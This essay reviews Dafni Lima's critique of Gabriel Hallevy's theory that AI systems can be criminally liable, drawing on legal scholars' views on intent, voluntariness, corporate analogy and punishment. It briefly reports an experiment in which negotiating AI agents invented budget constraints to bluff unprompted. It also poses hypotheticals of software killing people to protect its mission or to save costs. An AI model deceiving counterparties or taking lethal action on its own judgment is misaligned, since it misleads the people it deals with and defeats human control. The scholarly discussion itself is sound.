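# Dafni Lima's critique of Gabriel Hallevy on the criminal liability of AI

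## What did Hallevy propose, and what was Lima answering?

In *Could AI Agents Be Held Criminally Liable?* (*South Carolina Law Review*, vol. 69, 2018), Dafni Lima, a legal scholar at Durham University, doubts that a machine that causes harm can be a criminal. She uses "AI agent" to mean a system that acts with some independence from the people who made or use it. In her view, such a system does not perform the kind of acts that concern criminal law, and it cannot deserve blame or understand punishment. When it does harm, she considers whether the people around it are liable, and she accepts that sometimes nobody will be criminally liable. Alice Giannini's doctoral thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, goes through Lima's argument step by step.

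Lima ends by criticizing Gabriel Hallevy, who teaches criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel. Hallevy argues that a machine can be held criminally liable under existing law. He first made this argument in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), an article in the *Akron Intellectual Property Journal*. A Turkish lawyer later translated it with Hallevy's consent as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). Hallevy's book *When Robots Kill* (2013) dealt with homicide by physical robots, and his *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) extended the theory to every type of offence and to software with no physical body.

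### The parts of a crime

Lawyers divide a crime into an outward part, the *actus reus*, and a mental part, the *mens rea*. The *actus reus* is an act, or a failure to act where the law requires action. For some offences it also includes a particular result, such as a death, or particular circumstances. There are different grades of *mens rea*.

When a driver hits and hurts a pedestrian, the outward act is the same whatever the driver was thinking. The driver acted with intent if he steered at the pedestrian in order to hurt him. He acted with knowledge if he only wanted to get away from a robbery but was practically certain of hitting the man who stood in the one way out. He was reckless if he saw people on the crossing, realised that one of them might get hurt and kept going anyway. He was negligent if he was reading a text message and saw nobody, because a reasonable person would have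 been watching the road. Speeding itself is a strict liability offence in many legal systems, which means the prosecution has to prove only the speed and not any mental state.

Hallevy puts knowledge at the top of this scale, with a specific intent added for some offences, and negligence and strict liability lower down. His theory rests on the claim that criminal liability requires only the outward and mental parts of an offence, whether the offender is a human, a company or a machine. A spider can bite and a parrot can repeat a slander, but both lack the mental part, *mens rea*. On this view, that is why they commit no crime, and it doesn't matter that they aren't human.

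### Three models of liability

Hallevy opens the 2010 article with a death in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. In Hallevy's telling, a robot wrongly identified a 37-year-old worker as a threat to its task, calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into an adjacent machine, did so with its hydraulic arm and went back to work. He calls this a cold-blooded and premeditated killing and asks who should answer for it. Verbs such as "identified" and "calculated" already suggest that the robot reasoned about what it was doing. An engineer might describe the same event as an arm that kept moving with a man in its way, and the question of premeditation would not come up.

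Hallevy describes what he calls the "AI entity" by five marks of intelligence, which he takes from the AI researcher Roger Schank: communication, knowledge of oneself, knowledge of the outside world, goal-driven behaviour, and creativity. Creativity here means little more than trying something else when the first attempt fails, as when a robot with AI tries the door instead of hitting the windowpane again and again like a fly. Hallevy thinks most AI entities have all five marks by definition. He proposes three models of criminal liability for the crimes in which they take part.

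The perpetration-via-another model is the most conventional. It borrows an old rule about innocent agents, under which anyone who uses a child, or a person too mentally ill to form a criminal purpose, to commit a crime is guilty as the real perpetrator. Hallevy treats the machine as the innocent agent. He imagines a programmer who writes a factory robot's software so that it will burn the factory down at night, and a householder who buys a servant robot and orders it to attack anyone who comes in. The law attributes the robot's movements to the human, who had the criminal intent, and the robot, like a burglar's screwdriver, is not guilty of anything.

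Hallevy reserves this model for cases where the human does not use the machine's advanced capabilities, or where the machine is too old to have any. He argues that it does not fit cases where nobody designed the software to commit the offence, or where an AI entity "decides" to offend based on its own accumulated experience.

Hallevy applies a doctrine about accomplices to harm that nobody planned. American courts have used it to convict a person who helped with one crime of a further crime committed by a partner, provided the further crime was a natural and probable consequence of the plan. Under Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model, a programmer or user is similarly liable for an offence by the machine that they did not intend but should have foreseen. His main example is an autopilot instructed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm ahead,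 the software classifies this as a threat to the mission and kills him by cutting off his air supply or firing the ejection seat. In a second example, security software determines that the best defence against online threats is to enter websites it has classed as dangerous and destroy the programs it finds there, which is a computer crime.

The mental requirement here is only negligence, though Hallevy's wording is inconsistent. He says programmers and users must know that the offence is a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, but then defines a negligent person as someone who did not know this and should have. He must mean the looser requirement, because he goes on to describe negligence as a failure of awareness.

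The severity of the human's liability depends on whether they had a criminal purpose. The autopilot's programmer had none, so the most serious conviction available is negligent homicide, if the legal system has such an offence. If a programmer instead builds an AI entity to rob a bank, without instructing it to kill, and it kills someone who resists, Hallevy thinks a negligence conviction is too mild. He would convict the programmer of both the robbery and the killing, as though the programmer had intended the death, because he considers criminal schemes dangerous in themselves.

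Hallevy describes both models in terms of "the programmer," as if there were only one. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, two Nigerian lawyers, object to this in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2022). They imagine a self-driving car that kills an old widow. Its code comes from 2,000 programmers around the world, and its hardware comes from a cheap manufacturer with a record of ignoring safety rules. Tracing the fault to one person's code would be a huge task, and they argue that the manufacturer would escape liability under all three models. The practical difficulty is real, but the complaint about the manufacturer seems overstated. The logic of negligence does not limit it to people who write software, and Hallevy names manufacturers among the possible defendants in the 2015 preface.

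Hallevy is best known for the direct liability model, which also drew most of the criticism. Under this model, an AI entity that meets the outward and mental requirements of an offence is itself guilty of it, as a person would be. In Hallevy's account, criminal liability is not divided into shares, so the AI's guilt does not reduce any guilt the programmer or user bears on another basis.

Hallevy means the models to work in combination, as the autopilot case shows if some of its facts are changed. If the programmer wanted the pilot dead and wrote the software to kill him, the autopilot is a murder weapon and the programmer is liable through perpetration via another. In Hallevy's own version, the programmer merely failed to limit what the software could do to protect the mission, and so is liable for negligence. But the autopilot might also not have been an innocent agent, if it had registered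 that there was a man in the seat, that he needed air and that cutting off the air would remove him. Hallevy would then make the autopilot a defendant alongside the programmer.

Under Hallevy's proposal, if one AI entity programs another to commit a crime, the first is liable both directly and as a perpetrator via another. This chain of liability can extend through any number of humans and machines. Hallevy counts this as a benefit because it would make criminal liability much harder to evade. He also holds that courts could adapt the usual punishments to a machine, for example by deleting its software.

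### Finding a guilty mind in a machine

Hallevy thinks the outward part of an offence is easy to establish for an AI entity. If the entity controls a mechanism with moving parts, their movement counts as its act. A robot that swings its hydraulic arm and hits a bystander has therefore committed the act that assault requires. He does not ask whether the robot could have kept its arm still, or whether it willed the movement in any sense beyond controlling it. Omissions are even easier to establish, because the machine need only have had a duty to act and done nothing.

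Hallevy concedes that the mental part is the real legal difficulty in most cases. He addresses it by defining knowledge as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding those data. Many AI systems have cameras, microphones and touch sensors that pass data to a central processor for analysis, much as the human brain analyses data from the eyes, ears and hands. Advanced algorithms try to imitate the brain's process, and Hallevy judges the two not very different. He concludes that an AI entity can know things in the sense that criminal law requires.

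Hallevy argues the same way about specific intent, which he defines as having a purpose or aim that some event should happen. For murder, the aim is the death of a particular person. A programmer can give an AI entity a goal and have it take steps to reach that goal, and Hallevy argues that this is specific intent. He adds that most offences don't require specific intent, only knowledge.

Both definitions are very wide. A thermostat senses the temperature, processes the reading and switches the boiler on to reach a set temperature, but nobody thinks it knows that the room is cold in a legally relevant sense. Hallevy can answer that the word "understanding" excludes the thermostat, and that he is writing about much more capable machines. But then it matters how capable a machine must be. A review of *When Robots Kill* found that the book does not clearly state the minimum capabilities an AI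 needs. According to the reviewer, Hallevy holds that AI of varying competence can perform the *actus reus*, while only more advanced systems have the processing capacity for awareness and volition. He calls the systems that can be guilty "strong AI" but leaves readers to work out what the term covers. The same review reports that, in his view, strong AI can also commit offences of negligence and strict liability. An autopilot that failed to register the pilot when it should have might therefore be a defendant too.

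Hallevy grants that software may be unable to love or hate. He concludes only that an AI entity cannot commit the few offences, such as hate crimes, that require an emotion, and he sees no obstacle for other offences.

Hallevy then considers the people whom criminal law excuses even though they did the act, chiefly young children and the mentally ill. The law excuses children because they cannot grasp that what they do is wrong. He replies that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. He gives this important step very thin support, a footnote citing an article about a simulator for controlling a wheeled robot. A wheeled robot can stay within set limits, but that does not show that it understands that crossing them would be wrong.

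Hallevy would apply other defences to AI entities with some adjustments. A computer virus that disrupts an AI entity's operating system might count as intoxication, and a malfunction might support a defence similar to insanity. A police robot that carries out an unlawful arrest on orders would have the same defence as a human officer, unless the order was obviously illegal. He ends by placing the burden on those who oppose AI liability, asking why an AI entity that meets every element of an offence should be exempt.

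How much Hallevy wants machines to be prosecuted is less clear than his reputation suggests. His 2010 article reads as advocacy. It compares AI entities with companies, which also took a long time to come under criminal law, and treats the exclusion of machines as a wrong to put right. In the preface to his 2015 book, however, he allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, and argues only that if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, "this odd and weird consequence is inevitable". Someone who finds the result absurd could accept that conditional claim and conclude that the definitions need changing. Hallevy has kept the framework since Lima wrote. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019) restates the three models as ways of coping with AI crime "within the current definitions of criminal law". His 2024 version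 does the same, and its reference list does not include Lima.

### The order of Lima's argument

Lima disputes the first half of that conditional, denying that the current definitions, properly understood, cover machines at all. In Giannini's account, she starts with the act rather than taking Hallevy's models one at a time, and asks whether anything an AI agent does is voluntary and socially meaningful in the way that American and German criminal law require. She then considers blameworthiness, meaning that the offender could have obeyed the law and chose not to, along with the comparison with companies. Finally, she turns to punishment, which she thinks makes sense only for someone able to understand it.

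Lima then turns to human liability. She considers people who use an AI agent as an instrument, designers and operators who were negligent or reckless, strict liability, and *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes an employer or other principal answer for wrongs done by an agent in its service. Hallevy's two human-centred models also cover much of this, and both writers look to the same defendants when someone deliberately misuses a machine or is careless with one. They disagree about the direct liability model. Lima names Hallevy only at the end, in what Giannini calls the article's "punch line", where she argues that his theory is circular because it assumes that a machine could have a *mens rea*.

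## Can an AI agent commit a criminal act with a guilty mind?

Hallevy finds the outward part of a crime easy to establish for a machine, but Lima thinks the difficulty starts there. As Giannini reports, Lima takes her idea of an act from American and German criminal law.

The American part comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962 on which many US states have based their own criminal codes. Under the Code, nobody is guilty of an offence unless their conduct includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. An act is any bodily movement, but reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep don't count as voluntary. A man whose arm knocks over a vase during a seizure has therefore committed no crime. Most German scholars hold that the actor must be able to control the act and that the act must be socially relevant. Lima explains this as conveying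 social meaning, which spitting at a policeman does and sneezing near him doesn't.

Lima doubts that an AI agent's acts are voluntary or socially relevant. She gives the example of a robot that meets a table and changes its route. Nobody would call this voluntary, she argues, as long as the robot is following an algorithm, "however intricate", that makes it turn at obstacles. For the turn to be voluntary, the robot would need to be able to choose to keep hitting the table, even though going round is the only reasonable thing to do and helps it reach its objective. A person crossing the same room would also go round, probably without thinking about it, but she could have chosen to walk into the table.

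This test is hard to apply. Suppose an engineer adds a random number generator, so that the robot hits the table one time in ten. The robot now sometimes does otherwise, but it is no freer than before. Lima's wording excludes this case, because the robot must be able to keep hitting the table "if it so wishes". Applying the test therefore requires knowing whether the robot has wishes, which is a question about its mind. Her objection about the act thus depends a good deal on the mental part of the crime, which Hallevy admits is the harder part.

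Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, would move the whole question of voluntariness out of the *actus reus*. In their view, a sleepwalker who hits someone has done the outward part of an assault but is not liable, because the usual link between mind and behaviour is missing. They add that bodily movement is a poor model for crimes such as possessing a gun or erasing somebody's data.

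Lagioia and Sartor's main case is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that Swiss-based artists created to buy random goods from a darknet market. In 2014 they gave it $100 in Bitcoin a week to spend, and its purchases included fake designer jeans, 200 cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills. The public prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the bot and the pills, but dropped the case three months later and returned the bot. Lagioia and Sartor think the bot itself clearly carried out the purchase. On Lima's view, the bot had no choice about what it bought, and only the artists acted.

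The move helps Hallevy less than it seems to. On either account the sleepwalker is not liable, and a machine that moves without willing anything would not be liable either. Lima herself asks whether "voluntary bodily movement" has become an obsolete idea that the law should replace or expand. She also qualifies her conclusion by saying that AI agents do "not yet" seem capable of fully independent decisions, including self-destructive ones. Her claim here is therefore about the machines of 2018 and may not hold for later ones.

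### Is Hallevy's argument circular?

According to Giannini, Lima's final objection is that Hallevy assumes, rather than shows, that AI systems can satisfy *mens rea*. Lima objects that the concept was designed for humans, and that AI systems today are not at all like humans. She argues that anyone who agrees with Hallevy must already treat words such as "choice" and "intent" as mere technical terms that could be separated from human experience.

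The charge is easier to judge with Hallevy's reasoning in steps. One way to reconstruct it is this:

1. Anyone or anything that fulfils the outward and mental parts of an offence is criminally liable for it.
2. In criminal law, knowledge means taking in factual data and understanding them, and intent means having an aim that something should happen. (This is the premise Lima attacks when she calls the theory circular.)
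3. Some AI systems take in data, understand them and have aims.
4. Therefore, some AI systems can fulfil the mental part of an offence.
5. An AI system fulfils the outward part when a mechanism it controls moves, or when it has a duty to act and does nothing.
6. Therefore, some AI systems can be criminally liable.

Lima objects to premise 5 with her argument about the table and to premise 1 with her argument about blame. Other critics have objected to premise 3. In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of *When Robots Kill*, Charney complains that Hallevy writes as though his framework applied to existing technology, even though the robots of the time fell short of the awareness and volition he describes.

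Strictly speaking, the argument is not circular. An argument is circular if one of its premises already contains the conclusion, and premise 2 doesn't mention machines. Someone can accept Hallevy's definitions and still deny that any existing robot meets them, which is roughly what Charney does. The argument does rest on a premise that Lima disputes, but most legal arguments rest on disputed premises.

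The charge still has some merit. If Hallevy first takes everything specifically human out of the word "knowledge" and then asks whether a machine can know things, his definition has largely settled the answer. His vocabulary sometimes has the same effect. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, Hallevy writes that robots were no different from screwdrivers, cars or telephones while people used them as mere tools, and that the problem began when they became thinking machines. A reader who agrees that the machine thinks has accepted much of premise 3 before the argument starts.

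Lima's own position has a similar weakness. If *mens rea* by definition involves human experience, no discovery about a machine could show that it has a guilty mind. This is hard to reconcile with "not yet", which implies that the answer could change. She could mean that future machines might become enough like humans to share the relevant experience, but then she would have to say which similarities matter.

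The dispute is therefore about which definition is closer to existing law. The wording of the Model Penal Code gives Lima some support. The Code defines purpose as a person's "conscious object" and knowledge as being "aware" of something, and it defines neither in terms of data processing. These are ordinary words for human states of mind, and the drafters had no reason to think about other kinds. Hallevy can reply that courts convict people every day without asking what consciousness is.

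Hallevy's 2015 preface makes his conclusion conditional on the basic definitions of criminal law staying as they are. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks he assumes that machines ought to be punished. It doesn't answer Lima, because she disagrees with him about what the definitions mean now, and his conditional is true only if premise 2 states them correctly. A legislature could settle the matter by writing "human being" into its criminal code, which Hallevy would see as changing the law and Lima as spelling out what it already meant.

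### Intention as a plan

Lagioia and Sartor give premise 2 better support than Hallevy does. They start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a commitment to a plan, and from a type of software built on his ideas. Such a program stores beliefs about the world, goals (its "desires") and a library of plans. Each plan lists the actions to take and the conditions for starting and reconsidering it. When the program's beliefs change, it checks which plans now fit its goals and commits to one, and this commitment is its intention.

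In their example, a user tells a bot to spend up to 15 minutes looking for a song online and then buy it at the lowest price found. After 15 minutes, the bot has come to believe that a certain seller is cheapest and intends to buy from that seller. Giannini notices that Lima's robot can be described the same way. It believes there is a table in front of it, its goal is to reach the far wall, and it selects a plan to go left. On this account, it went left intentionally, even though Lima denies that it did so voluntarily.

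These words may now apply too easily. Lagioia and Sartor say a system has a belief if a situation puts it in an internal state that then makes it behave as the situation requires. A thermostat comes close to meeting that test. Their test for intention is stricter, because the system must weigh possible plans against its goals and choose one, which a thermostat doesn't do.

They also give a practical reason for taking machine intentions seriously. Two medical robots might each give a patient a fatal drug. The first follows the usual protocol and doesn't know the patient is allergic. The second knows about the allergy and gives the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of expensive treatment. Whether or not the robots are conscious, an engineer would want to fix them differently, by giving the first more information or a narrower job and by preventing the second from adopting such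 a plan.

Lagioia and Sartor's account has become harder to apply since 2019. It works best for software that stores its beliefs and plans in labelled lists, which an investigator can read. Most AI agents in 2026 run on large neural networks, which have no such lists. Lagioia and Sartor foresaw this problem and suggest that a court could instead ask the system to report its own states, though the system might lie, or presume that it intended the likely results of its actions, as courts often do with people.

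Even if all of this works, Lima could accept that the second medical robot has a plan to kill, in this technical sense, and still say that it never had the option of not killing. So the account shows that premise 2 is a reasonable way to talk about intention and wasn't devised merely so that machines could satisfy it, but it doesn't change the table.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), go further and argue that inner states have never mattered much in law. They treat intent as a legal tool for deciding which promises bind, who deserves blame and which risks need closer control. One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court held him to the agreement because a reasonable person would have taken the signature seriously.

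That works well for contracts, where each party needs to rely on what the other says and signs. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court insisted in 1952 on proof of criminal intent but accepted that juries normally infer it from the circumstances. The facts of that case seem to favour Lima. Morissette had openly collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, and his guilt depended on whether he really believed this. The jury had to infer his belief from outward evidence, but that evidence was a means of proving his intent rather than a definition of it.

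Gervais and Nay concede much of this. They write that intent in criminal law is a basis for moral blame as well as a way of allocating losses, and they don't join Hallevy in supporting direct liability. In their view, a court can treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular purpose, such as holding a company to a deal its software negotiated, without deciding that the software has a mind or is a legal person. The same behaviour might be enough for a civil claim but not for a crime. They compare AI systems to animals, which also pursue goals and get round obstacles. A dog that learns to dig under the fence to reach the neighbour's chickens is persistent and adaptable, but the law deals with its owner.

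Their position weakens Hallevy's argument, perhaps more than they intend. Their view of intent is about as functional as anyone's in this debate, yet they still don't think a machine can be guilty. If they are right, even a reader who grants premise 2 should reject premise 1.

### Who decides what counts as free?

Lima asks whether a robot could really have done otherwise, and both Lima and Hallevy assume that this question has a factual answer. In *Guilty Robots?* (2018), Simmler and Markwalder, criminal lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, question that assumption. They argue that nobody can prove that a human could have done otherwise either, because a defendant's actions also have causes and a court can't trace them all. The court treats the defendant as free because people in general treat one another as free. On this view, free will is something a society attributes to its members,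 and a society could come to attribute it to robots.

They don't think an AI agent can commit a criminal act with a guilty mind at random. Following the German legal theorist Günther Jakobs, they hold that criminal punishment exists to maintain people's trust in norms after somebody has broken one. They distinguish two reactions to a disappointed expectation. If a robot vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs, its owner learns from this and puts up a gate. If a neighbour steals a parcel, the parcel's owner insists that the neighbour should not have done it, rather than simply concluding that neighbours steal. Only a breach of the second kind of expectation calls for punishment. For a robot to be guilty, people would have to see its conduct as a challenge to the norm itself and still expect robots to obey.

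Simmler and Markwalder are clear that this was not the case in 2018, so they agree with Lima about the robots of the time. They think it might change, and mention a British experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot to spare its feelings. They also set out three routes for criminal law. It could keep the traditional picture of the free human agent, in which case no robot will ever be guilty, however advanced. It could keep using the language of free will while in practice basing blame on who disappoints people's expectations, which they consider the most realistic course. Or it could give up blame based on free will and find another way to uphold norms, which they consider the hardest course but the most promising in the long run.

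This reply is the most awkward for Lima, because she relies on the German idea that an act must carry social meaning. Social meaning depends on how people understand what happened. If enough people came to see a robot's conduct as defiance, it would have the social meaning she thinks it lacks, even if the robot itself had not changed.

But people can be wrong about what they are dealing with. Computer scientists call one such error the Eliza effect, after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding it didn't have. Simmler and Markwalder mention the effect and answer that humans misunderstand each other too. They do, but a misunderstanding between two people is normally about what one of them meant, and Eliza didn't mean anything. Lima needs to claim only that it would be a mistake to punish a robot because of such an error, and that would be hard to explain if attribution alone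 could make a robot guilty.

### Do learning systems choose?

Lima summarizes the problem by saying that an agent "programmed to choose A when it encounters B is not necessarily choosing". This describes a robot that follows a hand-written rule, but even in 2016 it did not describe every robot well. Gless, Silverman and Weigend wrote that year that a self-driving car is partly an engineer's product and partly self-taught. It is programmed to learn and to try new strategies, so neither its makers nor its users can foresee everything it will do. Lima's description fits AI agents in 2026 even less well. Their behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a network, rather than from a rule written for each situation. The same request can also lead to different actions on different runs, because the software usually picks its outputs partly at random.

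Gervais and Nay tested how far such agents depart from a script. In the first experiment, they told an agent to build a small web server with a login system, and sabotaged the work in fifty trials with missing software, blocked files, network conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, and in some trials it switched to a different programming language or wrote its own security code. It finished more often when all four kinds of sabotage were active than when the sabotage was mild, apparently because small fixes would not work and it had to start over. It never swapped its task for a different one, even in trials where it gave up.

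In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times without a template and reached a deal every time. They invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although nobody had told them to bluff.

Claude Code, an AI coding tool, built and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation with little human guidance, so it would be worth having people recheck its classification of the trials. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea of one fixed response to each situation.

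They don't show voluntariness in Lima's sense, though. Her words "however intricate" already cover a trained network, which is an algorithm even if no one wrote its rules by hand. The robot with the random number generator also showed that behaviour can be unscripted without being chosen. Gervais and Nay are most struck that the agent never drifted from its goal, but this could be evidence for Lima. An agent that finds five ways round the table but never gives up on crossing the room has a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goal, but no freedom that we can see to choose a different one. To meet her test, it would have to be able to turn against the task.

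Lagioia and Sartor describe something closer to this, which they call intelligent norm violation. A self-driving car that can't stop in time for a group of pedestrians might cross a solid double line to avoid them. It can do this if it represents the rule, weighs it against the pedestrians' lives and then decides whether to obey, but not if it treats the line as a fixed limit. The same ability would let it break rules for bad reasons. In 2019 they knew of prototypes but no such system in use, and engineers had to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe et al. (2025) point out that the most advanced AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, and they propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents.

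An agent that can read a law, recognise that its task would break it, and then either refuse or carry on is much more like a robot that could keep hitting the table. Even if training fixed the agent's choice, genes and upbringing may do the same for a human defendant's. According to Giannini, Lima accepts that criminal law bypasses the question of whether human will is free, so she needs a reason why the law can do this for humans but not for machines. She argues that criminal law is for beings who share the human experience and could have acted as the situation required, which is a claim about who can deserve blame.

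## Can a machine be blamed and punished, as corporations are?

Lima's argument about blame starts with why criminal law requires a guilty mind. As Giannini summarises it, *mens rea* and blameworthiness began as limits on state power, so that the state could punish only people who, in Lima's words, "could have risen to the occasion but chose not to".

This history could also support the case for convicting machines. If the requirement of a guilty mind exists to protect defendants from the state, it isn't obvious why a machine needs that protection. A robot has no liberty to lose, and a court could drop the requirement for robots alone. Lima could answer that the robot's owner still loses property, and that courts that got used to convicting machines without blame might do the same to other defendants.

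Lima's main reason is that an AI agent has no part in the human experience. But companies don't have experiences either, and courts in many countries convict them.

### Companies and the people in them

Hallevy relied heavily on the comparison with corporations in 2010, when he wrote that there was "no substantive legal difference" between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI entities. Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015) reproduces an email in which he described corporate liability as part of a "deal" that also gives companies basic rights, such as the right to sue people, including their own stockholders. He expected no significant difference for AI entities.

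Lima answers that companies consist of humans and AI agents don't. A company is a fiction that people created and act through, so it has a kind of humanity by proxy, whereas an AI agent can increasingly act with no human involved. American law gives her some support. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, an article by lawyers, cites the rule that a corporation's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". It gives the example of a small securities firm that leaves an AI agent to trade when its human traders are unavailable. If the agent manipulates the market while they are asleep, a prosecutor may find no employee with the necessary intent. German law, Lima's other main source, offers Hallevy even less support, because Germany fines companies under administrative law and does not convict them of crimes.

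Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, points out that American courts sometimes hold a company liable when none of its people are. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew and attribute the total to the bank, even if no single employee knew all of it. That is a problem for anyone who thinks a company's guilt is always the guilt of one person within it. It is less of a problem for Lima, because some human still knew each piece of what was attributed to the bank.

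Hu also tries to give robots a humanity by proxy. She borrows from the philosopher Peter French, who holds that a company acts intentionally when it acts on policies set by its internal decision structure. In Hu's version, the people who train a robot fill the role of that structure by giving the robot its moral goals, and it acts intentionally when it follows them. The difference between the two cases is one of degree. A board of directors can change a policy to suit a new situation, while a robot's trainers may have stopped working on it months earlier, but plenty of companies also run on policies that nobody has reviewed for years.

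Lima's answer is compatible with what she says about the robot and the table, though the two may seem to conflict. There, she says the machine is too closely tied to its program to act voluntarily, while here she says it is too independent of people to resemble a company. A pacemaker, for example, works for years without supervision but has no choice about anything it does. It follows, however, that greater autonomy would make AI agents less like companies without necessarily making them more like people.

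I think the more important difference is whom the punishment affects. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose work Giannini also reviews, observes that companies exist to make money, so a fine works directly against their purpose. A robot's purposes are less straightforward. A fine on a company also affects shareholders, who lose money, and managers, who can change how the company is run. Someone else would have to pay a robot's fine, so it would be simpler to fine that person.

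This refutes the claim that there is no substantive difference between companies and machines. It doesn't show that only humans and groups of humans could ever be liable, because a legislature could extend criminal law to machines for reasons unrelated to companies. Hu, who favors such a change, complains that Hallevy seems to think extending liability from companies to robots needs little justification.

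### What would a sentence do to a robot?

Hallevy believes courts could sentence a machine. Afflictor's *I Don't Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* reprints part of a *Washington Post* interview in which he says that any human punishment can also apply to a corporation or a robot with some "fine-tuning adjustments". He asks what a punishment means and then looks for an equivalent for the corporation or robot. His 2015 book does this for the death penalty, prison, suspended sentences, probation, public service and fines.

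An equivalent punishment may still achieve nothing, and Hallevy's claims on this point are fairly modest. According to Giannini, Hallevy thinks retribution and deterrence are useless against robots, though they may work on the humans who took part in the offence. That leaves rehabilitation, which means further machine learning that leads the system to better decisions, and incapacitation, the last resort for a system that cannot improve this way. If a warehouse robot kept running into people, a court would first order it retrained, then order it out of service if that failed.

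Hallevy's view that punishment can't deter an AI system fits badly with the rest of his theory. He infers that a system has intent when it foresees that its conduct will very probably cause a result and goes ahead. A system that can estimate the chance of a death should also be able to estimate the chance of a penalty. His definition of intent doesn't require fear or any other emotion, so he can't easily object that the penalty wouldn't frighten the system.

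Lima calls the debate about sanctions for AI agents "misplaced" because they can't understand punishment. She defines punishment as a collective response to crime, directed at an agent that can understand both its significance and its connection with what the agent did. On her definition, retraining the warehouse robot is a repair and scrapping it is a safety measure. Asaro makes a similar point about reform, which for him means changing someone's moral character. Fixing a fault in a machine that has no moral character is therefore not reform.

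Under her definition, anyone could still retrain the robot or take it out of service, and a safety regulator could order both, but these measures would not count as a sentence. The dispute over Hallevy's two remaining purposes is therefore about whether a criminal court should be involved, and a criminal trial would be a slow and expensive way to order a change to the robot's software.

Lima's definition is also not the only one available. Hu uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's, which has five conditions:

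- It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It is for an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence.
- Humans other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- An authority set up by the legal system imposes it.

None of these conditions requires the offender to understand anything. The first seems hard for a robot to meet, but Hu thinks it is enough that ordinary members of the community would consider the treatment unpleasant. This test seems too weak, because it would also let a court punish a car by crushing it, since most people would find being crushed unpleasant.

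Lima's own test has become harder to apply since 2018, because a chatbot can now explain why a court might order its retraining and which of its actions led to the order. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up a related objection to military robots, that nobody could appropriately be punished if one of them committed an atrocity, and considers whether the robots themselves could be morally responsible and fit to punish. Lima could reply that explaining a punishment is not the same as grasping what it means, but then she would have to say what more is needed. Retraining also poses a practical problem, because if it removes the system's record of what it did, the system can no longer understand the retraining as a punishment.

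### Punishing robots for people's sake

Another defence of punishing robots is that it would benefit humans. Hu limits her version to what she calls smart robots. Such a robot must make nontrivial moral decisions, meaning choices between actions that ordinary people might consider right or wrong. It must also be able to tell humans what it decided, what alternatives it had and how much weight it gave each one, and to act on its surroundings without immediate human supervision. A hospital robot that decides which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug, and can report why, might qualify, but a robot vacuum cleaner wouldn't.

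Hu thinks that when such a robot falls below society's minimum moral standards, a conviction would express the community's disapproval. This matters most to her when no human is sufficiently at fault, because without it nobody would be condemned. She also expects a conviction to ease the emotional harm to victims. Manufacturers and users who had done nothing wrong would have a reason to cooperate with investigators, and everyone who worked with robots would have a reason to install safeguards, because they would not want to see the robot sanctioned.

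Hu proposes a separate criminal code for robots, with minimum standards that society would decide collectively. The code could demand more of robots than the law demands of people, such as making a robot liable for failing to save a drowning stranger where a human passer-by has no duty to help. The penalties she proposes are destroying the robot, rewriting its moral algorithms, taking it out of use, and a fine paid from an insurance fund. The code would also give prosecutors a basis for charging manufacturers and trainers who failed to prevent a breach. Giannini doubts that this is fair to the humans. Hu wants a special code partly because robots can do things no human could. It is hard to see how a trainer could be guilty of failing to prevent something nobody could have imagined.

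Hu's reply to the objection that robots cannot understand wrongdoing is rather weak. She argues that a robot is a member of the moral community because people who know society's values train its moral algorithms. But such people also write law textbooks, and that doesn't make the textbooks members of the moral community. Her point about disapproval is better, because a community can hear a condemnation even if the robot can't. But a public inquiry can also declare that what happened was wrong without needing a defendant.

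In *Revenge against Robots*, published in the same journal issue as Lima's article, Mulligan (2018) focuses less on the message punishment sends to the community than on how the victim feels. In her example, a driver hits a pedestrian, a generous charity immediately pays all the pedestrian's costs, and the driver goes home and never thinks about it again. The victim has lost no money but may still feel frustrated. The victim lacks what Mulligan calls satisfaction, which means being back on a proper footing with the wrongdoer. She uses "revenge" to mean a way for the victim to get satisfaction, as distinct from retribution, which concerns what the wrongdoer deserves.

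Mulligan then argues that a robot can be the right target. Her example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day starts breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of that model does this, and its programmers can't explain it. The programmers are among thousands of causes of the damage, but Mulligan thinks the robot itself is the proximate cause, meaning the one close enough to the harm to count legally. If so, being angry with the robot is no less reasonable than being angry with a dog that bites the postman.

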